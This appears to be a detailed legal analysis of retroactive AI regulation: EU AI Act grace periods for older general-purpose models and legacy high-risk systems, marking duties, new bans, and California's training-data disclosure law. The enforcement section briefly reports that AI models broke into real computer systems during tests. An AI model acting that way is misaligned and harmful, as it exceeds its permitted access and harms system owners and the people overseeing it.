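It is harder to predict whether courts would uphold a retroactive civil penalty created by Congress. *Usery* casts doubt on retroactive liability that rests on deterrence or blame, and a fine has little other purpose, but courts have let retroactive civil penalties stand. They would be more likely to uphold a charge that paid for a measurable harm, such as writers' lost income. An agency could not impose a retroactive fine by regulation without express permission from Congress.

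In the EU the fine would almost certainly fail. A €10 million penalty for breaking a rule is likely to count as criminal, and Article 49 has no exception for laws with an important purpose. Even if a court decided the penalty was not criminal, the legislature would have to meet the conditions in *Racke*, and the company could not have known in 2023 about a rule written in 2027. German courts would treat the fine as true retroactivity.

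All of this assumes that the training was lawful at the time. If it broke the law in 2023, an authority could still fine the company in 2027 under the old rule, up to that rule's maximum fine in 2023, unless the time limit had expired.

#### The testing duty

The yearly testing requirement should be valid under both American and EU law. It applies because the company sells access to the model now, and would no longer apply if the company stopped selling access. An American court would not regard the requirement as retroactive, and the European Court of Justice would regard it as a new rule for the future effects of an existing situation. The company could still argue that the tests were disproportionate or that it needed more time to prepare.

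Small changes in wording could make the duty much more vulnerable to legal challenge. A requirement to have run certain tests in 2023 would apply to training that is already complete, and the company could no longer comply. The legislature might try to avoid this by banning the sale of any model without such test records. That rule would govern future sales, but it would still amount to a ban on this company's model.

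Open-weight models raise another difficulty because thousands of people may still run copies after the developer stops offering the model. A developer that still has the weights on its download page is offering the model today. But if it took the page down in 2026, a duty to test the model would be based entirely on a release it had already completed, and would look more like a new duty imposed for past conduct. The legislature could avoid this problem by placing the duty on whoever offers the model now, such as a cloud company that hosts it.

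#### The ban on a named model

The ban applies only to sales from 2028 onward, so it isn't retroactive under *Landgraf* or *Racke*. The company keeps its earlier income. An order to refund earlier customers would be retroactive, because it would attach a new liability to completed sales.

In the United States, a law that names a specific model may also be challenged as a bill of attainder, which the Constitution forbids. A bill of attainder is a law that singles out a person or group and punishes them without a trial. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected such challenges from the Russian software company Kaspersky in 2018, over a ban on its products in federal agencies, and from TikTok in 2024, over a law that named it. In both cases the court thought Congress was trying to prevent a future security risk, not to punish the company. A ban on a model would therefore be easier to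 defend if legislators based it on evidence of what the model can do rather than on its developer's past behaviour.

EU law has no direct equivalent, but the company could argue that the ban was disproportionate or broke the principle of equal treatment. The legislature would have to explain why it banned this model and left similar ones on the market.

### Bans that make a model worthless

A developer might object that this distinction between past and future doesn't reflect how much money the developer stands to lose. Suppose its model cost $500 million to train, about as much as Grok 4, and has earned back $100 million so far. A retroactive fine of $10 million would leave the developer free to recover the other $400 million. A ban on future sales could cost it that $400 million, 40 times as much as the fine, yet courts are more likely to strike down the fine.

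American courts have long accepted that forward-looking laws can reduce the value of property that people acquired lawfully before the laws existed. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a state's ban on making alcohol, even though a brewery built when brewing was legal lost about three-quarters of its value. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a federal ban on selling old artefacts containing eagle feathers, which covered even artefacts made from birds killed lawfully before the law protected them. The Court found no taking, partly because the owners could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. In 1992 it added that owners of goods ought to be aware that new regulation might make their goods economically worthless.

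A developer banned from offering a model would be in a similar position to the feather traders, since it would keep the weights. The developer might point out that the Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property, but the ban wouldn't require the developer to disclose any.

In *Swedish Match* (2004), a tobacco company challenged the EU's ban on selling tobacco for oral use. The European Court of Justice held that a business has no property right in its market share, which is only a temporary position that changing circumstances can take away.

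These rulings make more sense if the purpose of the doctrine is to let people obey the law. Nobody could have complied in 2023 with a rule written in 2027, but the company can comply with a ban by stopping its sales, and it then pays no penalty. That explains why a small retroactive fine can be more objectionable than an expensive ban. Investors can still lose money they have already spent, and courts mostly leave it to legislatures to soften that loss with compensation, grace periods or exemptions, though exemptions can also give companies a reason to keep old products in use.

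Courts sometimes intervene when a government has encouraged the investment. In 2010 Germany allowed its nuclear power plants to run longer, but in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, it reversed the extension and set fixed shutdown dates. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the shutdown in 2016, but ruled that operators were entitled to compensation for some investments they had made in reliance on the extension.

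The objection is weaker for most legacy models than the $500 million example suggests. By 2028, a model from 2023 would have few customers left, or its developer might already have retired it, as Mistral AI did with Mistral Small 3.1. The objection is strongest for a new and expensive model, especially if a regulator approved its release and then banned it within weeks. Even then, the developer would be more likely to win compensation or extra time than the right to keep offering the model.

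## The EU deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025

Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left this deadline unchanged, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

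Later models have no such grace period. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also calls the year before enforcement began on 2 August 2026 a grace period, but the duties already applied to new models during that year. A company that released a model in October 2025 without a copyright policy was breaking the law. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons published a month before the duties began, warned that private parties might sue over such breaches before the Commission could act.

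| First released in the EU | Duties apply | Commission can fine breaches of them |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
| October 2025 | From release | From 2 August 2026 |
| October 2026 | From release | From release |

If a model was still in training on 2 August 2025 and its provider expected the training to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission wanted the provider to notify it within two weeks.

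### What providers must do

By the deadline, the provider of an old model needs:

- technical documentation, which it must give to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- information for companies that build AI systems on the model;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- a public summary of the content used to train the model.

Open-source models without systemic risk need only the last two. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation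 and loss of control over AI.

The grace period covers all of these duties, though some are much harder to meet for an old model than others. To summarize data it collected in 2022, a company may have to reconstruct records that nobody kept. Testing the model for dangerous capabilities requires only the model and some computation, so a provider could do it as easily in 2025 as in 2027. The EU could have given providers two years for the summary and a few months for the tests. Because it set a single deadline, a company may offer an old model above the threshold until August 2027 without assessing its risks as the Act requires.

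This gap probably matters less now that old models are no longer the most capable ones. A company that also sells newer models must already meet the full obligations for those, and the European Commission accepts that some safeguards can be developed once and applied to every model. The gap matters more for a company whose only powerful model predates the cut-off.

Some old models may also leave the systemic-risk category before their provider has to comply. The category covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A provider that notifies a model from 2023 could therefore submit benchmark results to show that the model is now well below that level. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the full duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. The provider can't rely on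 its safeguards, because the Commission considers the model's capabilities without them.

### Retraining and unlearning

None of the listed duties expressly requires a provider to retrain a model, but a strict authority might read the copyright duty as requiring it. If a developer trained a model in 2023 on text from websites whose owners had reserved their rights, a copyright policy written in 2027 would not remove that text from the model.

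The Commission rules this out for many old models in paragraph 111 of its July 2025 guidelines. Providers of models released before the cut-off do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data in any of three situations:

- it is not possible to do so for actions performed in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

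A developer that scraped the web in 2022 without recording the source addresses can't tell which passages came from sites that had reserved their rights. It therefore can't remove them, and the second condition doesn't require it to try. A developer with complete records could find the passages and retrain without them, so to be excused it would have to argue that doing this is not "possible" for training it has already finished. The Commission does not explain whether "possible" refers only to technical possibility or also to cost. As a result, developers that kept poor records may get relief more easily than those that kept good ones.

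A provider that relies on this relief must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training summary. Because the summary is public, the provider may have to admit openly that it cannot show whose work it used. Rightholders could cite that admission in a lawsuit, where the guidelines would not protect the provider because they cover only the AI Act.

The condition about burden also allows old models to be treated differently from one another. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so a company that trained a model in early 2025 already knew it would have to summarise the data. If that company says it cannot reconstruct its records, it deserves less sympathy than one that says the same about a model from 2022. Paragraph 111 does not distinguish between models by training date, but the Commission could do so when it reads the justifications.

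### Updates by the original provider

The value of the grace period also depends on when an updated model becomes a new one. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission treats all of a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model. It expressly applies this view to the grace period in paragraph 109, stating that the later deadline covers old models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

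On this reading, a provider can update an old model heavily and keep the deadline of August 2027. Suppose it used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train a model released in June 2025, then used another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning in 2026. The new version might be far better at programming, and more dangerous in the hands of a hacker, but it would still count as the model released in June 2025.

The Commission had a good reason to define a model broadly. Providers of the most advanced models must assess risks continuously, and under a narrow definition they could present each version as a separate product and restart the assessment. The broad definition makes the duties harder to escape for models released after the cut-off, but easier to escape for older models, because it extends their grace period to work done long after the rules were known.

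Letting a heavily updated model keep its grace period is hard to reconcile with the usual purpose of such periods, which is to protect people who acted before a rule applied to them. A provider that trains a model further in 2026 can keep records and run tests as it goes. The wording of the Act also gives opponents some support. Recital 97 states that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and doesn't limit this to changes by outsiders. The EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission quotes, also allows a product to count as new after an important overhaul. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and it could decide that a heavily updated model lost its grace period.

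A model's deadline can depend on its pre-training run, as OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If it was a new model, OpenAI had to publish a training summary that same day. If OpenAI instead built it on the pre-training run of a model it already offered in the EU, the guidelines would support a claim to the later deadline. The name doesn't show which is the case, since a company can give an updated model a new name or keep an old name for a new model. Outsiders generally can't see which pre-training run a product comes from, so the Commission would have to ask OpenAI.

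Further pre-training is harder to classify. If a provider trains an old model on several trillion more tokens of general text, the Commission could treat this as later development of the same model or as a second large run that starts a new one. The guidelines support either reading, and treating it as the same model could give the provider more than a year of extra time to comply.

Providers that want a much better model have often started a new pre-training run, and the new model gets no grace period. But as post-training has grown, companies can improve an old base model more than they used to. The Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in light of experience and may amend or withdraw them. In May 2026, the page for the guidelines still carried the original July 2025 publication.

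### Changes by another company

When another company modifies a model, the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original training computation. If an outside company had carried out the reinforcement learning in the example above, it would have used half the original computation and exceeded that threshold. Its version would be a new model first released in 2026, so the company would seem to owe the duties from release. Because the original has systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified version does too, and the company would have to notify the Commission. The original provider could do the same training and wait until August 2027 to comply.

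Shortly before the guidelines appeared, Simmons & Simmons argued for a more lenient rule, under which every modified version of an old model would have the same deadline as the original, regardless of who modified it or how much. They thought any line between minor and substantial modifications would be arbitrary and hard for downstream users to apply. They also pointed out that a company can't properly document its changes to a model if nobody has yet documented the original.

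The Commission addressed part of this concern. Most modifications fall below the one-third threshold, so they create no new provider. A company that does become a provider needs to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also assess the risks of the modified model, and the original provider may have no assessment under the Act to share before August 2027. The firm's proposal would have avoided that problem but created a much larger exemption, since anyone could have built new products on an old model for two years without meeting the duties for them.

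The one-third test is also hard to apply when the original provider keeps its figures secret. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original computation, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, the results are far apart. If Mistral trained it on 14 trillion tokens, a third of the computation corresponds to about 4.7 trillion tokens of further training. With the fixed threshold, the limit is

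(10²³ ÷ 3) ÷ (6 × 24 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.23 × 10¹² tokens,

or about 230 billion, a twentieth as much. A company that trained the model on another trillion tokens would be a provider under one calculation and not under the other. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, which a guess based on Google's similar model could easily miss.

A more basic objection is that computation is a poor measure of how much a change matters. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A short period of further training can restore material that a developer had tried to make a model forget, and it can use so little of the original computation that it would fall far below the one-third threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but a company that found its computation far below the limit would have little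 reason to expect this.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. That suggests the original provider should foresee smaller ones and include them in its assessment. This division of work makes sense for models released after August 2025, but for older models it means no one has to assess small changes until August 2027, because the company making the change isn't a provider and the original provider's assessment isn't due yet.

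The test uses computation, which is easier to measure than risk, and avoids burdening thousands of companies that make small adjustments to models. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would pass the threshold and described the test as mainly forward-looking.

### Three old models in August 2027

If a company released a powerful model in May 2025 only through its own API and switches it off in June 2027, the model will have been on the market for two years without the company ever owing a risk assessment for it under the Act. The company might not have planned this. Few customers may still use an old model by 2027, and Mistral retired its hosted version of Mistral Small 3.1 much sooner. A company that promises six months' notice and wants to shut a model down before the deadline would have to announce the shutdown by the start of February 2027.

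It is less clear whether the company still owes paperwork for the retired model. Article 111(3) makes no exception for retired models, but *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks last until a model's retirement. Instructions for companies building on the model would be pointless once nobody can use it. A training summary could still help an author who wants to know whether the company used their books. The safest assumption for the company is that it owes the summary and the copyright policy, but the Commission may not think a case over a retired model is worth pursuing.

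If the company keeps the same model on sale and updates it every few months, in the Commission's view the deadline doesn't move, and on 2 August 2027 all the duties apply to the model as updated by then. The company must document the updates as well as the original training, and keep the documentation current. Paragraph 111 should help much less with data from the updates, because the company chose that data after the rules were public and would struggle to explain why it kept no record. If the company replaces the model with one from a new pre-training run, the replacement has no grace period, even if it is offered under the same name.

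An open-weight model can stay in use after its developer retires it, and under the guidelines the developer remains its provider even if another company hosts the download. Mistral Small 3.1 requires little paperwork, but a larger model could bring much heavier obligations. By the Commission's formula, a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.1 trillion training tokens, less than a third of what Google used for its much smaller model. The open-source exemption then no longer applies, and from August 2027 the developer must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. It can test the model, warn users and publish a safer version, but it can't monitor or correct the copies people already have.

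### Enforcement since August 2026

Through the AI Office, the European Commission can demand information from a provider, obtain access to its model and test it, require the provider to reduce risks, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers available when those discussions are not enough.

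According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said these requests went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

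A developer whose models all predate August 2025 could reply that its summary isn't due until August 2027. If it has updated those models since, it would have to rely on the Commission's broad definition of a model to give that answer, and explain which pre-training run each product came from. The requests could therefore reveal how many current products depend on the grace period.

By then the Commission was also under pressure over newer models, after models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests that summer. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*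 (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover a model that a company is still testing, because the Act is built around placing products on the market. An old model is already on the market, but its provider's duties are not yet due. Article 111(3) postpones those duties without mentioning the Commission's powers, so the Commission could argue that it may already test an old model and request its withdrawal if the tests reveal a serious danger. The provider would answer that the Commission cannot act against it for lacking safeguards it does not owe until 2027. That answer is convincing if the provider is only missing documents,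 but weaker if the model is dangerous, because a withdrawal would stop future sales without penalising the provider for anything it did before the deadline.

Even a successful withdrawal might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and is using a different one. He would rather know which powers can prevent the next incident. If the replacement comes from the same pre-training run, the Commission could use its broad definition to treat the two as one model and extend its demands to the replacement.

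The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In August 2027 the office will become responsible for every older model still on offer at once, while newer and more capable models keep arriving. It will probably check few of the old ones closely. Unless a rightholder or customer complains, it may not examine a provider's claim that retraining or finding its records would be too burdensome.

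## EU rules for AI systems already on the market

Most people encounter AI through systems built on models, such as a tool that ranks job applicants or software that reads medical scans. Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers of old general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply, but many high-risk systems already on the market never have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Providers of older systems that generate text or images had only four months to start marking the output as AI-generated. The Act's bans apply to systems of any age.

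| System | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk use listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Either of these, if intended for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
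| Component of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark its output by 2 December 2026 |
| Used for a banned practice | No cut-off | The ban applies from its start date |

### The exemption for high-risk systems

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The high-risk category also includes AI that is a regulated product, or part of one, where safety law requires an outside body to check the product. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. Before release, they carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

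Article 111(2) exempts "operators" of old systems, a term that covers companies using a system as well as those selling it. If a hiring tool is exempt, so are the employers who screen applicants with it.

The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed both dates because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and it also moved the cutoff for exempting systems already on the market. The old text exempted systems on the market before 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still gave that date in May. The amended text refers to the dates when the high-risk rules begin instead of naming a date.

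The cut-off therefore moved by 16 months for Annex III uses and by two years for products, although the product rules were delayed by only one year. Under the old wording, an AI medical device first sold in early 2027 would apparently have had to comply that August. Now it is exempt as long as its design stays the same. If legislators postpone the rules again, the exemption will automatically cover more systems.

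Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The provider's instructions, documentation and sales material determine a system's intended use. A vendor that advertises one hiring tool to both shops and city councils would have to upgrade at least the version it offers to councils, and might find it simpler to upgrade the tool for all customers than to maintain two versions.

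### Later copies of an old system

EU product law usually applies to each item separately. A toaster that reaches the market after a new safety rule begins has to meet the rule, even if the manufacturer sold thousands of identical toasters before. Under Recital 39 of the 2026 amendments, however, if a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk AI system before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too.

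A company could therefore sell one copy of a tool in November 2027, begin marketing it in 2028, and claim the exemption for every later sale. The exemption, which the recital calls a "grace period", has no end date for systems sold to private companies.

The word "lawfully" limits the exemption somewhat. A tool that broke data protection law in 2027 might not qualify, though the recital doesn't specify which laws count. The meaning of "unit" is also unclear for hosted software, since a vendor may run a single copy for a changing list of customers. The most natural reading is that each new customer counts as another unit, because otherwise a vendor that shipped its software on discs would get a better exemption than one that ran it on a server.

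### A hiring tool retrained in 2032

If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes it, every copy is exempt from the full rules, including one that a new customer buys in 2032. A competitor that releases a nearly identical tool in January 2028 must meet the full rules from its first sale.

In 2032 the first company retrains its tool on recent job applications. It loses the exemption if this is a significant change in design, a phrase the Act doesn't define. Holistic AI's *Recital 177* reproduces the Act's only explanation, which treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act does define that term, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A change made after release is a substantial modification if:

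- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment; and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

This definition fits the old hiring tool badly because the tool never had a conformity assessment. An authority could argue that every later change was unforeseen. The company could reply that a change cannot affect compliance with requirements the tool never had to meet. The legislators do not seem to have intended either reading.

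*Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to record a system's design before the cut-off, including its training methods, types of data, decision thresholds and sample inputs. Anyone could then compare a later version with that record, which substitutes for the missing assessment. The firm also considers the test for losing the exemption different from the Act's other tests for changes. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 177, though the test has to be adapted somewhat when there is no assessment to compare against.

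CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, examines a similar tool, which a retailer uses to rank applicants and periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE doesn't decide whether such retraining is a substantial modification. For a system that has been through a conformity assessment, the answer depends largely on whether the provider planned for retraining at that stage.

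The competitor can include a retraining plan in the conformity assessment for its January 2028 tool, then follow that plan every year without repeating the assessment. The exempt tool has no approved plan, so the same retraining might bring it under the full rules.

#### The test for old medical devices

The EU has already had to decide what counts as a significant change to old medical devices. When a new law on devices began to apply in 2021, manufacturers could keep selling many older ones for several years, provided that they made no significant change to the design or intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) sorts examples of software changes into two groups:

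| Not significant | Significant |
|---|---|
| Fixing a bug to restore the original specification | Changing an algorithm in a way that may alter diagnosis or treatment |
| Security updates | Major changes to the software's architecture |
| Reducing delays | Replacing a user's input with an automatic control loop |
| Adding a language to the interface | Adding a medical function that may alter diagnosis or treatment |

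By analogy, retraining would end the hiring tool's exemption if it changed which applicants made the shortlist, and that is usually the reason for retraining. An update that produced the same rankings faster would leave the exemption in place. Even if the company kept the same algorithm and only fed it new data, retraining would change the model's weights, so the effect on an applicant could be the same as that of new code.

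The analogy is limited because the guidance isn't binding and has no example about retraining. The guidance also isn't entirely consistent about algorithms. Its flowchart classifies any change of algorithm as significant, but its text exempts some changes that don't affect diagnosis or treatment.

A stronger reason not to copy the device test exactly is that old devices got a narrower exemption. They had to keep meeting the earlier device laws and follow the new law's rules on monitoring and incident reporting, and their extra time runs out at the end of 2027 or 2028. The hiring tool may never have faced a comparable check, and its exemption has no end date. This favours a stricter reading of "significant" for AI than for devices.

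However, a strict reading would need an exception for repairs. If the vendor discovered that its tool underrated older applicants, it might hesitate to retrain the tool to correct the fault if doing so would end the exemption. The Medical Device Coordination Group avoids this problem by not counting corrective changes that a national authority has assessed and accepted. Article 111 has no such exception, but the Commission could suggest one in the guidelines it is preparing on substantial modification.

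#### Other changes to the tool

Changes other than retraining could also end the exemption. CERRE describes a retailer that starts using its hiring tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. Under the Act, a customer that makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system. The retailer would then have a provider's duties for its own version, while the vendor's unchanged copies would presumably stay exempt.

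A change of use alone is harder to judge, for example if the retailer extended the unchanged software from entry-level jobs to every vacancy. The device guidance treats a new group of patients as a significant change and a narrower group as an insignificant one. But Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design, while Recital 177 also mentions changes in intended purpose. The article prevails if the two conflict, so a vendor could reasonably argue that identical software keeps its exemption when it is used more widely.

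The vendor may also have to replace the model its tool runs on. Many new hiring tools rely on a general-purpose model that another company hosts, and the host may retire it within a year, as Mistral did with Mistral Small 3.1. A vendor that depended on such a model could not sell the same tool unchanged from 2027 to 2032. CERRE says that switching models could also be a substantial modification if it significantly affects accuracy. The exemption is more useful to vendors that run their own copy of an open-weight model, or that use older and simpler techniques.

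### The loophole objection

Before the amendments passed, Soares (2026) interviewed several critics for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole". He warned that postponing the rules would encourage companies to release high-risk systems early, especially the riskier ones, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large share of high-risk systems would never have to comply.

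The EU's data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had similar concerns. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights. They also recalled that in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, they had opposed exempting existing systems.

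The Act justifies the exemption on grounds of legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who already use the systems. Without the exemption, a hospital that bought diagnostic software in 2023 could lose it if the vendor had gone out of business or would not pay for an assessment. Some requirements also cover how the provider chose and checked its training data, which the provider may be unable to reconstruct. The GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still apply to an exempt hiring tool, so applicants keep some protection.

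These reasons are persuasive for a system from 2023 but much weaker for one first sold in November 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force. Its developer would have known the main requirements throughout, even if the detailed standards came late. Late standards are a reason to give companies more time, but not to exempt a system permanently. The 2030 deadline for public authorities also suggests that legislators thought many old systems could be upgraded. Someone rejected by a private employer may have as much at stake as someone rejected by a city council.

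The EU could have postponed the rules without enlarging the exemption. If it had kept the exemption's old cut-off of 2 August 2026, systems released after that date would have had until December 2027 to comply, and companies would have had no reason to rush products to market. Providers would have lost the certainty that a lawful product could stay on sale unchanged, but they would at least have had advance warning.

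The loophole's importance depends partly on how long companies can leave a system unchanged. Because models improve every few months, a vendor that freezes its product to avoid an assessment may lose customers to one that doesn't. That should limit the rush that Lagodinsky predicted. Competition offers less protection where buyers care more about price than quality, or where the people affected by a system's mistakes aren't the ones paying for it, such as applicants screened by a tool they didn't choose.

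A system left unchanged also keeps its old faults, a problem that also arose under rules that exempted old power plants. Authorities may find it hard to tell how common this is with AI, because exempt high-risk systems don't have to be registered in the EU's database.

### Four months to mark AI-generated content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) has required newly released systems to put machine-detectable marks on synthetic content. The new Article 111(4) gave providers of systems released before then until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission had proposed six months, to February 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025, *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*), but the final law shortened this to four months.

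The short deadline makes sense because this duty concerns a system's future output. Van Eecke and Eastwood give watermarks, metadata and digital tags as examples of marking. A provider can add metadata to an image file without changing the model that made the image or having records of its original training. Exempting old systems would also have weakened the rule for everyone, because people could infer very little from a missing mark if many older image generators produced unmarked pictures.

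Providers can't add marking to copies that people have already downloaded, so anyone who wants unmarked images can keep using an old one.

Articles 111(2) and 111(4) may conflict if an old system is both high-risk and generative, such as a hiring tool that writes a summary of each candidate. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts some old high-risk systems from the whole Act apart from the bans, while Article 111(4) requires marking without mentioning any exemption. The marking duty should probably prevail because it is the more specific rule. Otherwise, a system would be exempt from a duty that applies to harmless chatbots because it is high-risk.

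### Banned practices and old systems

Article 111(2) leaves the Act's bans in force, so a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules and still be illegal. The original bans, which include certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation, have applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendments added two more from 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate or sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Existing systems got no extra time beyond the roughly four months that everyone had between the amendments' publication and the start of the new bans.

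A provider breaks the new bans if its system is intended to make such material, as with "nudification" apps that digitally undress people in photographs. A provider also breaks them if the material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. An ordinary image generator with weak filters could fall into this second category.

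Providers of old hosted systems can comply without retraining them from scratch. The European Union's examples of safeguards include filters, limits on use, abuse detection, and training a model to refuse certain requests. The EU also lists cleaning the training data, but that comes too late for a model that has already been trained.

The wording of the bans makes them hard to apply to systems released earlier. They cover only a system's first release ("placing on the market"), its supply for first use ("putting into service") and its use. A company that released a nudification app in 2024 and still offers it in 2027 could argue that it placed the app on the market before the ban existed. The ban on use would not cover many of its customers, because the Act's definition of a deployer (a person or organisation using a system) excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity.

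This argument should fail. The Commission reads the original bans as covering old systems, and there are at least two ways to reach the same result for the new ones:

- Each new customer can count as a new supply. The rule that one early sale covers later ones would not help the company, because Recital 39 limits it to the exemption for high-risk systems.
- A company that generates the images on its own servers is arguably using the system itself, for exactly the purpose that the law forbids.

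A fine for images the company helped create in 2027 would not be retroactive, because it would punish conduct that took place after the ban began. The duty to correct misuse also makes little sense if a provider's responsibility ends on the day of release. The company might answer that a ban backed by large fines must be clear, and that a court should read unclear wording in its favour.

The hardest case is a developer that published the weights of an image model in 2024 and took down its download page before December 2026. The developer no longer supplies or runs the model. The amendments call only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and they give open-source releases as an example. Authorities could still act against anyone who builds a new app on the old weights, since the app would be a new system. Private users who run the model on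 their own computers would mostly be a matter for national criminal law.

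## California's training-data disclosure law and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, even for systems they released up to four years before the requirement began. The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and the first deadline was 1 January 2026, with no extra time for older systems. Systems from before 2022 are exempt unless the developer has substantially modified them since. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it, and the courts have not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

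### What developers must disclose

Civil Code section 3111 requires the summary to cover twelve topics. The developer must describe the sources or owners of its datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, the number and types of data points, and any cleaning or processing. It must give the period when it collected the data and the dates it first used them. It must also state whether it bought or licensed the data, whether it used synthetic data, and whether the datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

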